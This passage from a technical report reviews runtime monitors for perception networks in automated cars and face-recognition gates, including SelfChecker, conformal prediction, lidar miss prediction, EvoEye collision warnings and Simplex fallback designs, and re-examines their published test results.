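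SelfChecker cannot detect an error that all the layers share. If a network treats a poster as a pedestrian from the early layers onwards, the layers all agree on the wrong class and SelfChecker raises no alarm.

### Rules over activations and inputs

Gopinath and colleagues originally developed Prophecy as a method for extracting rules from a trained network. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, were the first to use it as a monitor. They gave it examples that a network had classified correctly and incorrectly, and a decision tree learned which activation values in each layer went with each outcome. A rule might be "if unit 7 is above 0.3 and unit 12 is off, the answer is usually wrong". In use, each layer's rules classify the network's answer as correct or incorrect, and the monitor reports the majority result, or "uncertain" if there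 is a tie. The tool described in *Prophecy* (2025) includes a command for this kind of monitoring. Its newer version runs the decision trees directly, because searching a long list of rules was too slow at runtime.

Prophecy needs examples of errors to learn such rules, but a good network makes few errors on its training data. The traffic-sign network in the 2018 pattern experiments misclassified only 0.02% of its training images. Xiao and colleagues say a shortage of errors also limited the success of ConfidNet, an earlier method that trains a second network to predict the probability the first assigned to the true class.

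DeepInfer starts with a condition on the output and works backwards through the layers to find what must be true of the input, without learning from examples of errors. For example, if a tiny network computes y = 0.5 × ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y must be at least 0.5, then the ReLU unit must output at least 1, so x₁ − x₂ must be at least 1. This is the weakest precondition, the condition met by exactly those inputs that give an acceptable output. For larger networks, DeepInfer has to approximate. It counts how often the features of a new input violate their preconditions, compares this count with thresholds from validation data and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

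DeepInfer's developers tested it on tables with up to 28 columns, such as bank records. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 input values, and a condition on the brightness of one pixel means little. Pinconschi and colleagues found that the published program could not run on images until they modified it. DeepInfer also depends on which outputs the developers define as acceptable. If any output in a certain range is acceptable, a wrong answer within that range gives no reason for an alarm.

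SelfChecker, Prophecy and DeepInfer are mainly suited to inputs that resemble the training data, according to Pinconschi and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a separate out-of-distribution detector to SelfChecker, which would first check whether an input differs from the training data.

### Learning to predict missed objects

Researchers designed most of these scores for classifiers, but a car needs detectors, and a detector's most dangerous error is to miss a person. Newer monitors learn to predict this error directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one trained on examples labelled by whether the detector missed a safety-critical object. It contrasts this with earlier work that combined softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores to estimate the size of the error. A missed pedestrian and a slightly misplaced box may add similar amounts to such an estimate,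 although only the missed pedestrian is likely to be fatal. *TRIM* (2026) tracks five statistics of a lidar detector's activations over successive frames.

These monitors need many correctly labelled examples of missed objects, and because they are neural networks themselves, they can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) try to reduce such failures. Their monitor takes 2.49 milliseconds to predict collisions from data produced by several modules of a driving system. A search program then looks for simulated situations in which the monitor is wrong, and the developers retrain the monitor on them. This can correct blind spots that the simulator can reproduce, but not those caused by something it leaves out.

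### Checks on the input image

SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues published in 2020, needs no access to the driving network. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder trains only on ordinary driving images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The suspicion score is the reconstruction error:

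error = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_n − x̂_n)²] ÷ n

where x is the original value of each pixel and x̂ the rebuilt one. To set the threshold, the developers fit a curve to the errors on normal images and choose the value that, for instance, only 5% of them should exceed. At ten frames a second, 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour if each frame counted separately, so a practical monitor has to combine the results of many frames.

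Xiao and colleagues timed SelfOracle and three monitors that use the network's own computation. One of the three, Dissector, trains small extra classifiers on the network's inner layers.

| Monitor | Time per check, image classifiers | Time per check, steering networks |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 1.0–1.8 ms | 43–46 ms |
| ConfidNet | 1.0–1.4 ms | Not applicable |
| Dissector | 30–63 ms | Not applicable |
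| SelfChecker | 26–43 ms | 63–68 ms |

The classifiers worked on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, so these times are a poor guide to how long a full-size camera image would take. On the steering networks, both monitors analysed 32 frames before raising an alarm. Xiao and colleagues accept that the monitoring is too slow for real-time driving and propose running the calculations for different classes in parallel.

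SelfOracle needs only the camera image, so it works with products whose networks cannot be inspected. But it also gives an image the same score whichever network is driving, so it cannot detect that a particular network has never learned to recognise an ordinary-looking cyclist. Tiny adversarial changes hardly affect the reconstruction error, while a harmless but unusual mural could raise it considerably.

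### Comparing sensors, models and frames

A car with several sensors can compare their results. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that first marks out a safe zone around the car and ignores everything outside it. Inside the zone, it compares the objects that different perception networks find. Engineers use a hazard analysis to set a tolerance for each property, such as position, and a larger difference triggers an alarm. If a camera network placed a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and a lidar network gave 12.4 metres, a monitor with a one-metre tolerance would accept both results. If the camera network found no pedestrian, the monitor would raise an alarm.

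When the networks disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which network is at fault. In this design, the software leaves inconsistent results out of the combined picture. This could remove a real pedestrian whom only the lidar network had detected, so the planner also needs to receive the alarm.

The comparison is simple, but the car must carry the extra sensors and run the extra networks. The benefit depends on how independent the networks' errors are. If two networks each miss one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss one object in a million. If a tenth of each network's misses have a common cause, such as dark clothing in heavy rain, both miss about one object in 10,000. A comparison cannot reveal these shared errors, because neither network detects the object.

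A monitor can compare successive frames without needing another sensor. An object 20 metres away in one frame and 26 metres away a tenth of a second later would have to be moving away at 60 metres a second, so at least one position is probably wrong. Labels that keep changing, as they did before the Uber crash, and objects that suddenly vanish are also warning signs. These checks take little time and need only the object list, but they can't detect a mistake that stays the same from frame to frame.

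Engineers can also use temporal logic, a formal language, to write rules about the order of events. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies such rules to learned embeddings, so the rules can refer to situations that are hard to describe with positions and speeds. One example rule requires a robot gripper to keep hold of an object until it reaches a box. The monitor covers only behaviour that somebody has written a rule for.

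### Conformal prediction

All these scores need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing one with a mathematical guarantee. For a classifier, the developers set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each example they calculate

s = 1 − probability that the network gave to the right class

Conformal prediction makes a classifier return a set of classes instead of a single one. Developers first run the network on n labelled examples that were not used in training, and score each example as 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct class. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of errors they will tolerate. In use, the software returns every class with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is the chosen score.

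With 19 examples and α at 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.96, the software returns the set of classes with a probability of at least 0.04. For the road sign with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the set is "stop sign or yield sign". A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set contains more than one class.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right class with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network, although a poor network will produce large sets.

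It depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 examples is equally likely. Independent examples from a single distribution meet this condition. The condition fails when a car drives into its first snowstorm or an attacker chooses the input.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If only 2% of the examples were recorded at night, the sets could contain the right class in 91.8% of cases by day and never at night, and the average would still be 90%. In a service where 40% of the driving is at night, the average would fall to 55%. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets too. With only 19 calibration examples, about one set in 12 would give a true rate below 80%, so developers normally use hundreds or thousands of examples.

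The same procedure can limit false alarms. If the developers apply it to a monitor's suspicion scores on ordinary inputs, at most a share α of such inputs will trigger an alarm on average. This guarantee does not cover how many real errors the monitor catches, and even a monitor that produced random scores would have it.

Some extensions of conformal prediction relax its main assumption. One gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new conditions, but the developers have to know how the conditions differ. Another adjusts the threshold after each error, but in traffic there is rarely a way to tell which of the network's predictions were wrong. Conformal prediction adds almost no time to a check, so the main difficulty is obtaining labelled examples that match the conditions of use.

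### Checks at the face camera

Unlike self-driving cars, face recognition systems can usually request another picture. Their most common runtime check is a quality score, calculated before the comparison. Early methods measured visible properties such as sharpness, lighting and head angle. These make it easy to tell the traveller what to change, but they can mislead, because a particular network may recognise a blurred face or fail to recognise a sharp one.

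Later methods use the recognition network itself to estimate image quality. SER-FIQ computes the embedding several times with dropout and rates the image as poor if the embedding changes a lot between runs. MagFace trains the network so that the length of the embedding reflects quality. This takes no extra time but works only with networks trained this way.

Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *TransFIRA+*, define recognisability by the position of the embedding. For each person in a labelled collection, they average the embeddings of that person's images to get a centre. The score of an image is then

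margin = similarity to the person's own centre − similarity to the nearest other person's centre

An image with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a margin of 0.1, and so does one with 0.3 and 0.2. If the margin is negative, the image is closer to somebody else, so zero is a natural cutoff. At a gate, the software doesn't yet know who the person is, so it cannot calculate the margin. Tu and colleagues therefore train a copy of the recognition network to predict the margin from the image alone. The prediction takes roughly as much computation as the recognition, and the developers need the network's weights and a labelled collection of faces.

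The method was tested on long-range surveillance video, where the system combines many frames of the same person. With a network not trained on such video, the system accepted only 8.5% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million when it weighted every frame equally. Removing frames with a predicted margin below zero and giving more weight to the better ones raised this to 59.8%. A single photograph at a border gate would not benefit in the same way, because there are no other frames to use.

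A face check can fail even when the margin is positive. An image with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 passes the cutoff, but 0.3 is below the match thresholds of 0.34 to 0.53 in Dai and colleagues' experiment. A quality score also cannot prevent a false match between two people who look alike, because both pictures may be excellent.

Presentation-attack detection checks whether a living person is in front of the camera, which image quality does not show. The simplest detectors are networks that examine the same image for traces of paper, screens or masks. They need examples of attacks for training and take about as long to run as another small network. Some systems add an infrared or depth sensor, because a flat photograph lacks the depth of a real face. Others ask the user to turn their head or blink, or light the face with a sequence of colours and check that the reflections change in step.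 These active tests take several seconds.

Each of these checks covers only some attacks. A depth sensor stops a flat photograph but not a well-made mask. A request to nod or blink stops a still picture, but the fraudsters in the Chinese tax case had prepared videos of faces doing both. An unpredictable sequence of colours is harder to prepare for, although software that alters the video quickly enough could imitate the reflections. To guard against injected video, the camera can sign every frame with a secret key stored inside it. A valid signature proves which camera supplied the frame, but the camera would also sign frames showing a mask, so the system still needs a presentation-attack detector.

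## How well runtime monitors perform in tests

Testers need data with known network errors to score a runtime monitor. In a car, the most important error is often failing to detect a road user. Researchers at Queen's University Belfast measured how well a monitor could find such errors in CenterPoint, the lidar detector described earlier.

### Missed road users in lidar frames

The monitor in *TRIM* reads activations from a trained CenterPoint network without changing its weights. The activations come from two blocks of early and middle layers and a later stage called the neck, with 640 channels in total. Each channel is a map of the area around the car, which the monitor reduces to its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. That gives 3,200 numbers per frame. The most successful version leaves out the neck and uses 1,920. A small network then takes the numbers for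 four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that CenterPoint has missed something in the latest one.

The test used 6,019 frames from 150 scenes in the nuScenes dataset, none of which were in the monitor's training data. A frame counted as an error if any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car had no detection of the right class within 3 metres. There were 918 such frames, or 15.25%.

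| Suspicion score | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence from CenterPoint itself | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

CenterPoint's own confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed road user. A frame counted as suspicious if even its most confident detection was weak, but frames with a missed road user tend to contain more objects, at least one of which usually gets a high confidence.

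Using four frames instead of one removed about 300 of roughly 4,170 false alarms at 95% recall. This small gain depends on the choice of layers. When the monitor also used the neck, the extra frames raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall almost unchanged, at 82.7%. The researchers compared the layers on the same 150 scenes used for the final results, which may make the best combination look slightly better than it is.

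### The price of high recall

The AUROC of 0.704 sounds moderately good, but it hides how often the monitor would interrupt a car. At 95% recall, the counts are

errors flagged = 0.95 × 918 ≈ 872

correct frames flagged = 0.759 × 5,101 ≈ 3,872

share of frames with an alarm = (872 + 3,872) ÷ 6,019 ≈ 79%

share of alarms that are real = 872 ÷ (872 + 3,872) ≈ 18%

A frame picked at random has a 15% chance of containing a missed road user, and an alarm raises that chance only to 18%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since about 46 of the 1,275 unflagged frames (3.6%) contained a miss. The monitor is therefore better at identifying frames in which the detector has worked, but it identifies only about a quarter of them.

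A lower recall reduces the number of alarms:

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Frames with an alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% | 18% |

Catching the last few errors causes the most false alarms per error. Raising recall from 50% to 80% adds about 5 false alarms for each additional error caught, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 13. At 99% recall, every version of the monitor flagged more than 90% of the correct frames.

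These figures depend on a broad definition of error. Missing a parked car hidden behind a lorry counts as much as missing a child stepping into the road. Errors also include misses brief enough for the tracker to bridge and detections more than 3 metres out of place. Nobody has measured how well the monitor finds dangerous misses. If one miss in ten were dangerous and the monitor found dangerous and harmless misses equally well, fewer than 2% of its alarms at 95% recall would be for dangerous misses.

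The monitor could also give some advance warning. The version with all three groups of layers had an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as for the current frame. This may be partly because the detector often still misses the same road user half a second later.

The monitor is fast enough to use at runtime. Calculating the statistics took less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card, and the small network took 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers call the study preliminary and present the monitor as a signal that needs little computation and should be combined with other evidence, a modest description that fits the alarm counts.

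### Repeating three published monitors

A monitor's published results may also be hard to reproduce. Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of SelfChecker, which compares a network's inner layers with its output, and DeepInfer, which checks whether an input meets conditions worked out from the network. They then compared both with Prophecy, which learns rules about activations.

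The researchers reproduced SelfChecker's results on the only network its developers had supplied, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They reproduced DeepInfer's results on two of four tabular datasets, covering house prices and diabetes, but not on the other two, covering bank customers and credit. Some of DeepInfer's scripts contained hard-coded values or left out part of the program. Neither tool ran on the other's kind of data until the researchers changed the code, whereas Prophecy ran on both kinds.

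To rank the tools, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes in one number:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

Here a is the number of errors flagged, b the number of correct results flagged, c the number of errors missed and d the number of correct results accepted. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that raises alarms at random scores about 0.

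By this measure, the study put DeepInfer first on tables, with an average of 0.41, ahead of SelfChecker at 0.33 and Prophecy at 0.31. On images it put SelfChecker first at 0.68 and DeepInfer close behind. However, some of the counts behind this ranking are impossible. They credit DeepInfer with flagging 3,938 errors on CIFAR-10, although the network made only 1,955. The researchers appear to have swapped the errors flagged with the correct results flagged for both DeepInfer and Prophecy. Swapping them back makes the totals agree with the network's record and changes the comparison considerably:

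| Monitor on CIFAR-10 | Errors flagged, of 1,955 | Correct results flagged, of 8,045 | Published MCC | MCC after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 1,251 (64%) | 239 (3%) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DeepInfer, adapted for images | 1,492 (76%) | 3,938 (49%) | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 186 (10%) | 91 (1%) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, balanced training examples | 1,423 (73%) | 1,511 (19%) | 0.50 | 0.47 |

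SelfChecker performs clearly better here and needs no correction. Prophecy improved greatly once its training examples had a better balance of right and wrong answers, as expected for a method that has to learn from errors.

The ranking of monitors on tabular data is unreliable. For the first bank network, the same swap lowers DeepInfer's MCC from 0.59 to 0.04, which is hardly better than random alarms. SelfChecker's published counts for that network imply 538 errors, but the network made 202, and no simple swap corrects the counts. The study gives good evidence that SelfChecker works on one image classifier, but it does not establish which monitor is best for tabular data.

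SelfChecker also used the most computing resources. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 32 minutes and about 43 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 minutes and 4 gigabytes for Prophecy. Checking the 10,000 test images, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels, took more than 22 minutes, or 0.135 seconds each, which is longer than a lidar frame lasts.

With SelfChecker, 84% of the alarms were real, a far higher share than in the lidar test. This is largely because the classifier was wrong on almost one image in five. If a network were wrong on only 1% of images and SelfChecker kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 18% of its alarms would be real. A monitor for a more accurate network therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate to keep the same share of real alarms.

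### Predicting collisions in simulation

Since many detection errors are harmless, a monitor can try to predict collisions instead. Cheng and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind, EvoEye, on the Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. Simulated sensors fed Apollo's own perception software, so the test included its detection errors. EvoEye reads the messages that the perception, prediction, planning and control modules send one another. It uses the latest five sets of messages, recorded 20 times a second, to estimate whether the car will crash within 3 seconds.

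In the highway simulations, six other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly. In the junction simulations, the car had to cross while five other vehicles turned or drove across its path. Cheng and colleagues used separate runs to set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of safe frames. They compared EvoEye with an autoencoder used to detect unusual messages, and with a simple rule based on time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet at their current speeds.

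| Result with the 5% threshold | Highway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Frames within 3 seconds of a crash flagged by EvoEye | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| The same, autoencoder | 11.1% | 23.4% |
| The same, time to collision | 0% | 35.0% |
| Runs with a crash in which EvoEye raised an alarm | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Runs without a crash in which EvoEye raised an alarm | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |

EvoEye was much better than the alternatives when judged frame by frame. Over whole runs, its near-perfect detection of crashes is less impressive because it also raised an alarm in most of the safe runs. On the highway, 37% of the runs with an alarm ended in a crash, compared with 33% of all runs.

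A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of safe frames, worked better at the junction. EvoEye then raised an alarm before 64 of the 99 crashes and in only 4 of the 33 safe runs. On the highway, it still raised a false alarm in 30 of 50 safe runs. The results differ so much between the two settings that a single figure for EvoEye's performance would mean little.

With the 5% threshold, the median warning came 2.8 seconds before a crash at the junction, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision rule. A car at 40 kilometres an hour takes about 1.6 seconds to stop under hard braking, so the earlier warning could give it time to stop. On the highway the median was 4.2 seconds. EvoEye's task was to predict crashes within 3 seconds, so more than half of the highway warnings came when the correct prediction was still "no crash". Some may have been false alarms that happened to precede a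 crash.

With the strict threshold, the share of frames EvoEye flagged before junction crashes rose from 25.2% to 48.4% after it spent six hours searching for its own errors and learning from them. Six hours of randomly chosen simulations raised the share to 42.0%, so most of the gain came from more data. On the highway, the targeted search raised the share from 25.0% to 32.3%, while random simulations lowered it to 14.9%. The search therefore helped more on the highway, where crashes were rarer. With the 5% threshold, EvoEye still missed about two thirds of the dangerous highway frames that the original monitor had missed, and about half of those at the junction.

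A third of the highway runs and three quarters of the junction runs ended in a crash, a far higher rate than on any real road. In ordinary driving, a monitor that flagged 5% of safe frames at 20 frames a second would flag 3,600 frames an hour, nearly all of them false alarms. The tests covered only two kinds of situation, both in the training data. No car reacted to the alarms, so the results measure warning time, not crashes avoided.

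### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs because a network is more likely to fail on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores do not measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means the network is undecided between the classes it knows, and a large distance means the input has produced unusual activations. An input from a completely different source may cause neither. For example, a classifier that has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to have some of those features.

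They demonstrated this by training a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. The classifier was 95% accurate on the three classes it was trained on, but the Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two largely overlapped.

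Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of the information needed to tell them apart is missing from the activations. This gave the classifier an advantage over monitors in use, which can't train on the unfamiliar images they will meet. On a hard set of unfamiliar classes, its AUROC was still below 0.95, even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data. The researchers treat the gap between this score and a perfect 1 as an error that no monitor of those activations can remove. That may be too strict, since their classifier could only draw a straight boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

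The distance formula also causes errors. Limiting it to the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who does not know what a car will meet has no way to choose the directions.

Monitors that rely on confidence scores can reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. Networks are less confident about these photographs, even though they come from the same source as the training data. Confidence scores separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. In tests of 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores of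 this kind also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

### Why the usual remedies fall short

Li and colleagues also tested several ways to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, including ensembles and related Bayesian methods, which measure how much predictions differ among networks that fit the training data. With more training data, these networks become more alike, so their predictions may also match on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with a Bayesian classifier, detection got worse as the training set grew.

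Developers can also train a network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images. In tests, this improved the detection of most unseen classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That would be a bad trade-off for a car, because recognising a pedestrian in fog matters more than flagging the fog as unusual.

Another option is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. The method works if developers can collect examples that resemble the inputs the network will receive, but they cannot do this for rare events on the road.

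A more principled approach might seem to be a model of the probability p(x) of each familiar input x, with an alarm whenever p(x) is low. But by Bayes' rule,

p(unfamiliar | x) ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x)

where p(x | unfamiliar) is the probability of x among unfamiliar inputs. The answer therefore depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like, which a model of familiar ones does not include.

For example, suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives higher suspicion scores to numbers farther from 0, in either direction, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives higher scores to larger numbers and has an AUROC of 0.92. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be larger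 than the familiar ones. If they were centred on −2, it would do far worse than chance.

The argument about what these scores measure is convincing. It gives a good reason to distrust a single high AUROC, which may only mean that the tester chose unfamiliar images that were easy to spot. The scores still have some use, because the same experiments show that larger networks with more varied training data detect unfamiliar images better. Most of the evidence, however, comes from classifiers of still photographs.

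Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a single score cannot show what kind of change has occurred. Several detectors trained on CIFAR-10 separated ordinary images from altered or unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for the different kinds of change overlapped heavily. The researchers prove that different sources of data can produce exactly the same distribution of a given score. They propose collecting several statistics while a generative model removes noise from the image in steps. Identifying the kind of change would matter in a car because a dirty lens and an unknown animal call for different responses.

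### Counting errors caught and availability lost

Following earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, Dario and colleagues argue that a monitor does not need to detect unfamiliar inputs if it can detect wrong answers. They propose that testers should always judge a monitor that reads a network's activations or outputs by how well it distinguishes the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

Some of the results above should therefore count differently. If a network is uncertain about a photograph of a cup beside a spoon and mislabels it, the monitor's alarm is a success in a test of errors but a false alarm in a test of unfamiliarity, because the photograph comes from a familiar source. If the network recognises a pedestrian in unusually thick fog, the monitor scores better on a test of unfamiliarity by rejecting that correct result. The test of errors is more useful to a driving company.

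Calling a dog a cat is an error by any standard, but a monitor that reads only the network's activations cannot detect it when the activations for dogs and cats overlap. Better scoring reveals this weakness but does not give the monitor the information it needs.

Dario and colleagues applied their approach to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They placed three monitors in a row:

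- Before the network runs, a set of rules checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended landing conditions.
- Another check compares the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) with the training images.
- After the network has run, the last monitor checks whether values from its final layer fall within ranges recorded for correct detections.

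The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The researchers also made 15 altered copies of each image, using five kinds of damage, such as fog and blur, at three strengths. The alterations left the recorded position and angle unchanged, so the rules could not detect them. That makes it possible to measure what the image and network monitors add. Applying the rules to the training data also showed that only 64% of the 12,212 original training images met the intended conditions.

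An image counted as dangerous if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or placed the runway's outline too inaccurately. The researchers measured each monitor's safety gain (the dangerous images it rejected), residual hazard (the dangerous images it accepted) and availability cost (the safe images it rejected).

These measures show an operator's trade-off more clearly than an AUROC does. At 95% recall, the lidar monitor would reject 872 frames with a missed road user and accept 46. It would also reject 3,872 frames without a miss. Lowering the recall to 80% would reduce that last number to about 2,560, but the monitor would then accept about 184 frames with a miss. Whether that is an improvement depends on how dangerous the misses are and what the car does after an alarm.

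The counts still treat every frame as a separate decision. Ten alarms in a row about the same hidden cyclist help little more than one, while a single false alarm can cause needless braking. A better test would let the car act on the alarms in a simulator and count the collisions prevented and the unnecessary stops. For comparison, it should also run the same car without the monitor, and with a rule that needs little computation, such as time to collision, in the monitor's place.

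### Scoring a monitor at a face check

In face verification, a monitor can aim to prevent false rejections or false matches, which testers need to measure separately. The surveillance-video test by Tu and colleagues measured how much recognition improved when the system dropped poor frames or gave them less weight. That improvement benefits the system directly, but it does not show what share of individual errors the monitor would flag at a border gate.

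For false rejections, a tester can sort genuine pairs (two images of the same person) by image quality, remove the worst and recalculate the false non-match rate. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1,000 of 100,000 genuine pairs, and the 2,000 pairs with the lowest quality include 600 of these. Removing them lowers the false non-match rate from 1% to 0.41%, whereas removing 2,000 pairs at random would leave it at about 1%. The quality score has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, which might be acceptable at a gate where travellers can take another picture.

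Monitoring for false matches is much harder. If one in 100,000 accepted travellers were an impostor, a monitor with SelfChecker's rates on CIFAR-10 would have a 64% chance of flagging that person and would also flag about 3,000 genuine travellers. Measuring the monitor's recall would also take a large test. At a false match rate of one in a million, collecting 30 false matches takes about 30 million comparisons. If the monitor flagged 19 of the 30, its measured recall would be 63%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, even if the errors were independent.

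## What follows an alarm: fallback, safety cases and rules

A runtime monitor can prevent an accident only if the system has a safer option after an alarm and enough time to use it. Engineers have to build that option into a car in advance because a moving car, unlike most identity checks, cannot wait.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known fallback design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Nesti and colleagues describe it as having a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that normally drives, and a safe controller that does less but is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A safety monitor switches control between the two. The safety argument rests on the two simple parts, the safe controller and the monitor, so nobody has to prove that the network is right.

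The monitor has to hand control to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a failure. At 40 kilometres an hour a car needs about 9 metres to brake, so switching when an obstacle is 5 metres away is too late. Nesti and colleagues calculated such a limit for an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright, by working out the positions and speeds from which a classical controller could bring the pole back. When a hard push made the network lose control, the monitor switched to the classical controller before the pole left that range, and it returned control to the network once the pole was steady.

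Their second test used a small rover in a corridor. The monitor read only lidar distances and divided the space around the rover into three zones. In the outer two, it limited the rover's speed to 1.5 and 1 metres a second. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and stricter limits would have caused many false stops.

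This monitor reacts when a wall is too close, whether the cause is a recognition error, a late output or an intruder who has changed the speed command. It does not use the network's activations or confidence. Where software can measure the danger directly, doing so is a strong alternative to monitoring the network itself. This is harder in traffic, because the monitor first has to detect the obstacle.

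Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that does this with a conventional lidar algorithm. The geometry of the laser beams guarantees that the algorithm detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 15 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 52 kilometres an hour, if the reaction time is ignored. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

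Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator by making the driving network behave as if an obstacle were absent. A second version also used the network's lane detection, so the safety layer braked hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. Each test had ten runs, and a run ended if the car braked to a full stop.

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
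| Network alone | Crashed in every run | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No crashes, stopped every time | Finished 1 of 10 |
| With lane detection | No crashes, stopped every time | Finished 7 of 10 |

The safety layer prevented every crash, but without lane information it also stopped the car in nine of ten harmless situations. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planner and allowed it to search for another path before braking. The car then finished 29 of 39 routes.

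The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a child running into the road. The version with lane detection also relies on the lanes being detected correctly.

### When stopping is dangerous

If an automated car can no longer drive safely, European regulations require it to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually by pulling over or stopping. The state it reaches is called the minimal-risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that "minimal" means only the lowest risk available at that moment. Stopping on the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, but stopping in a motorway lane is not normally considered safe. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that stops without analysing its surroundings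 has not performed a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries.

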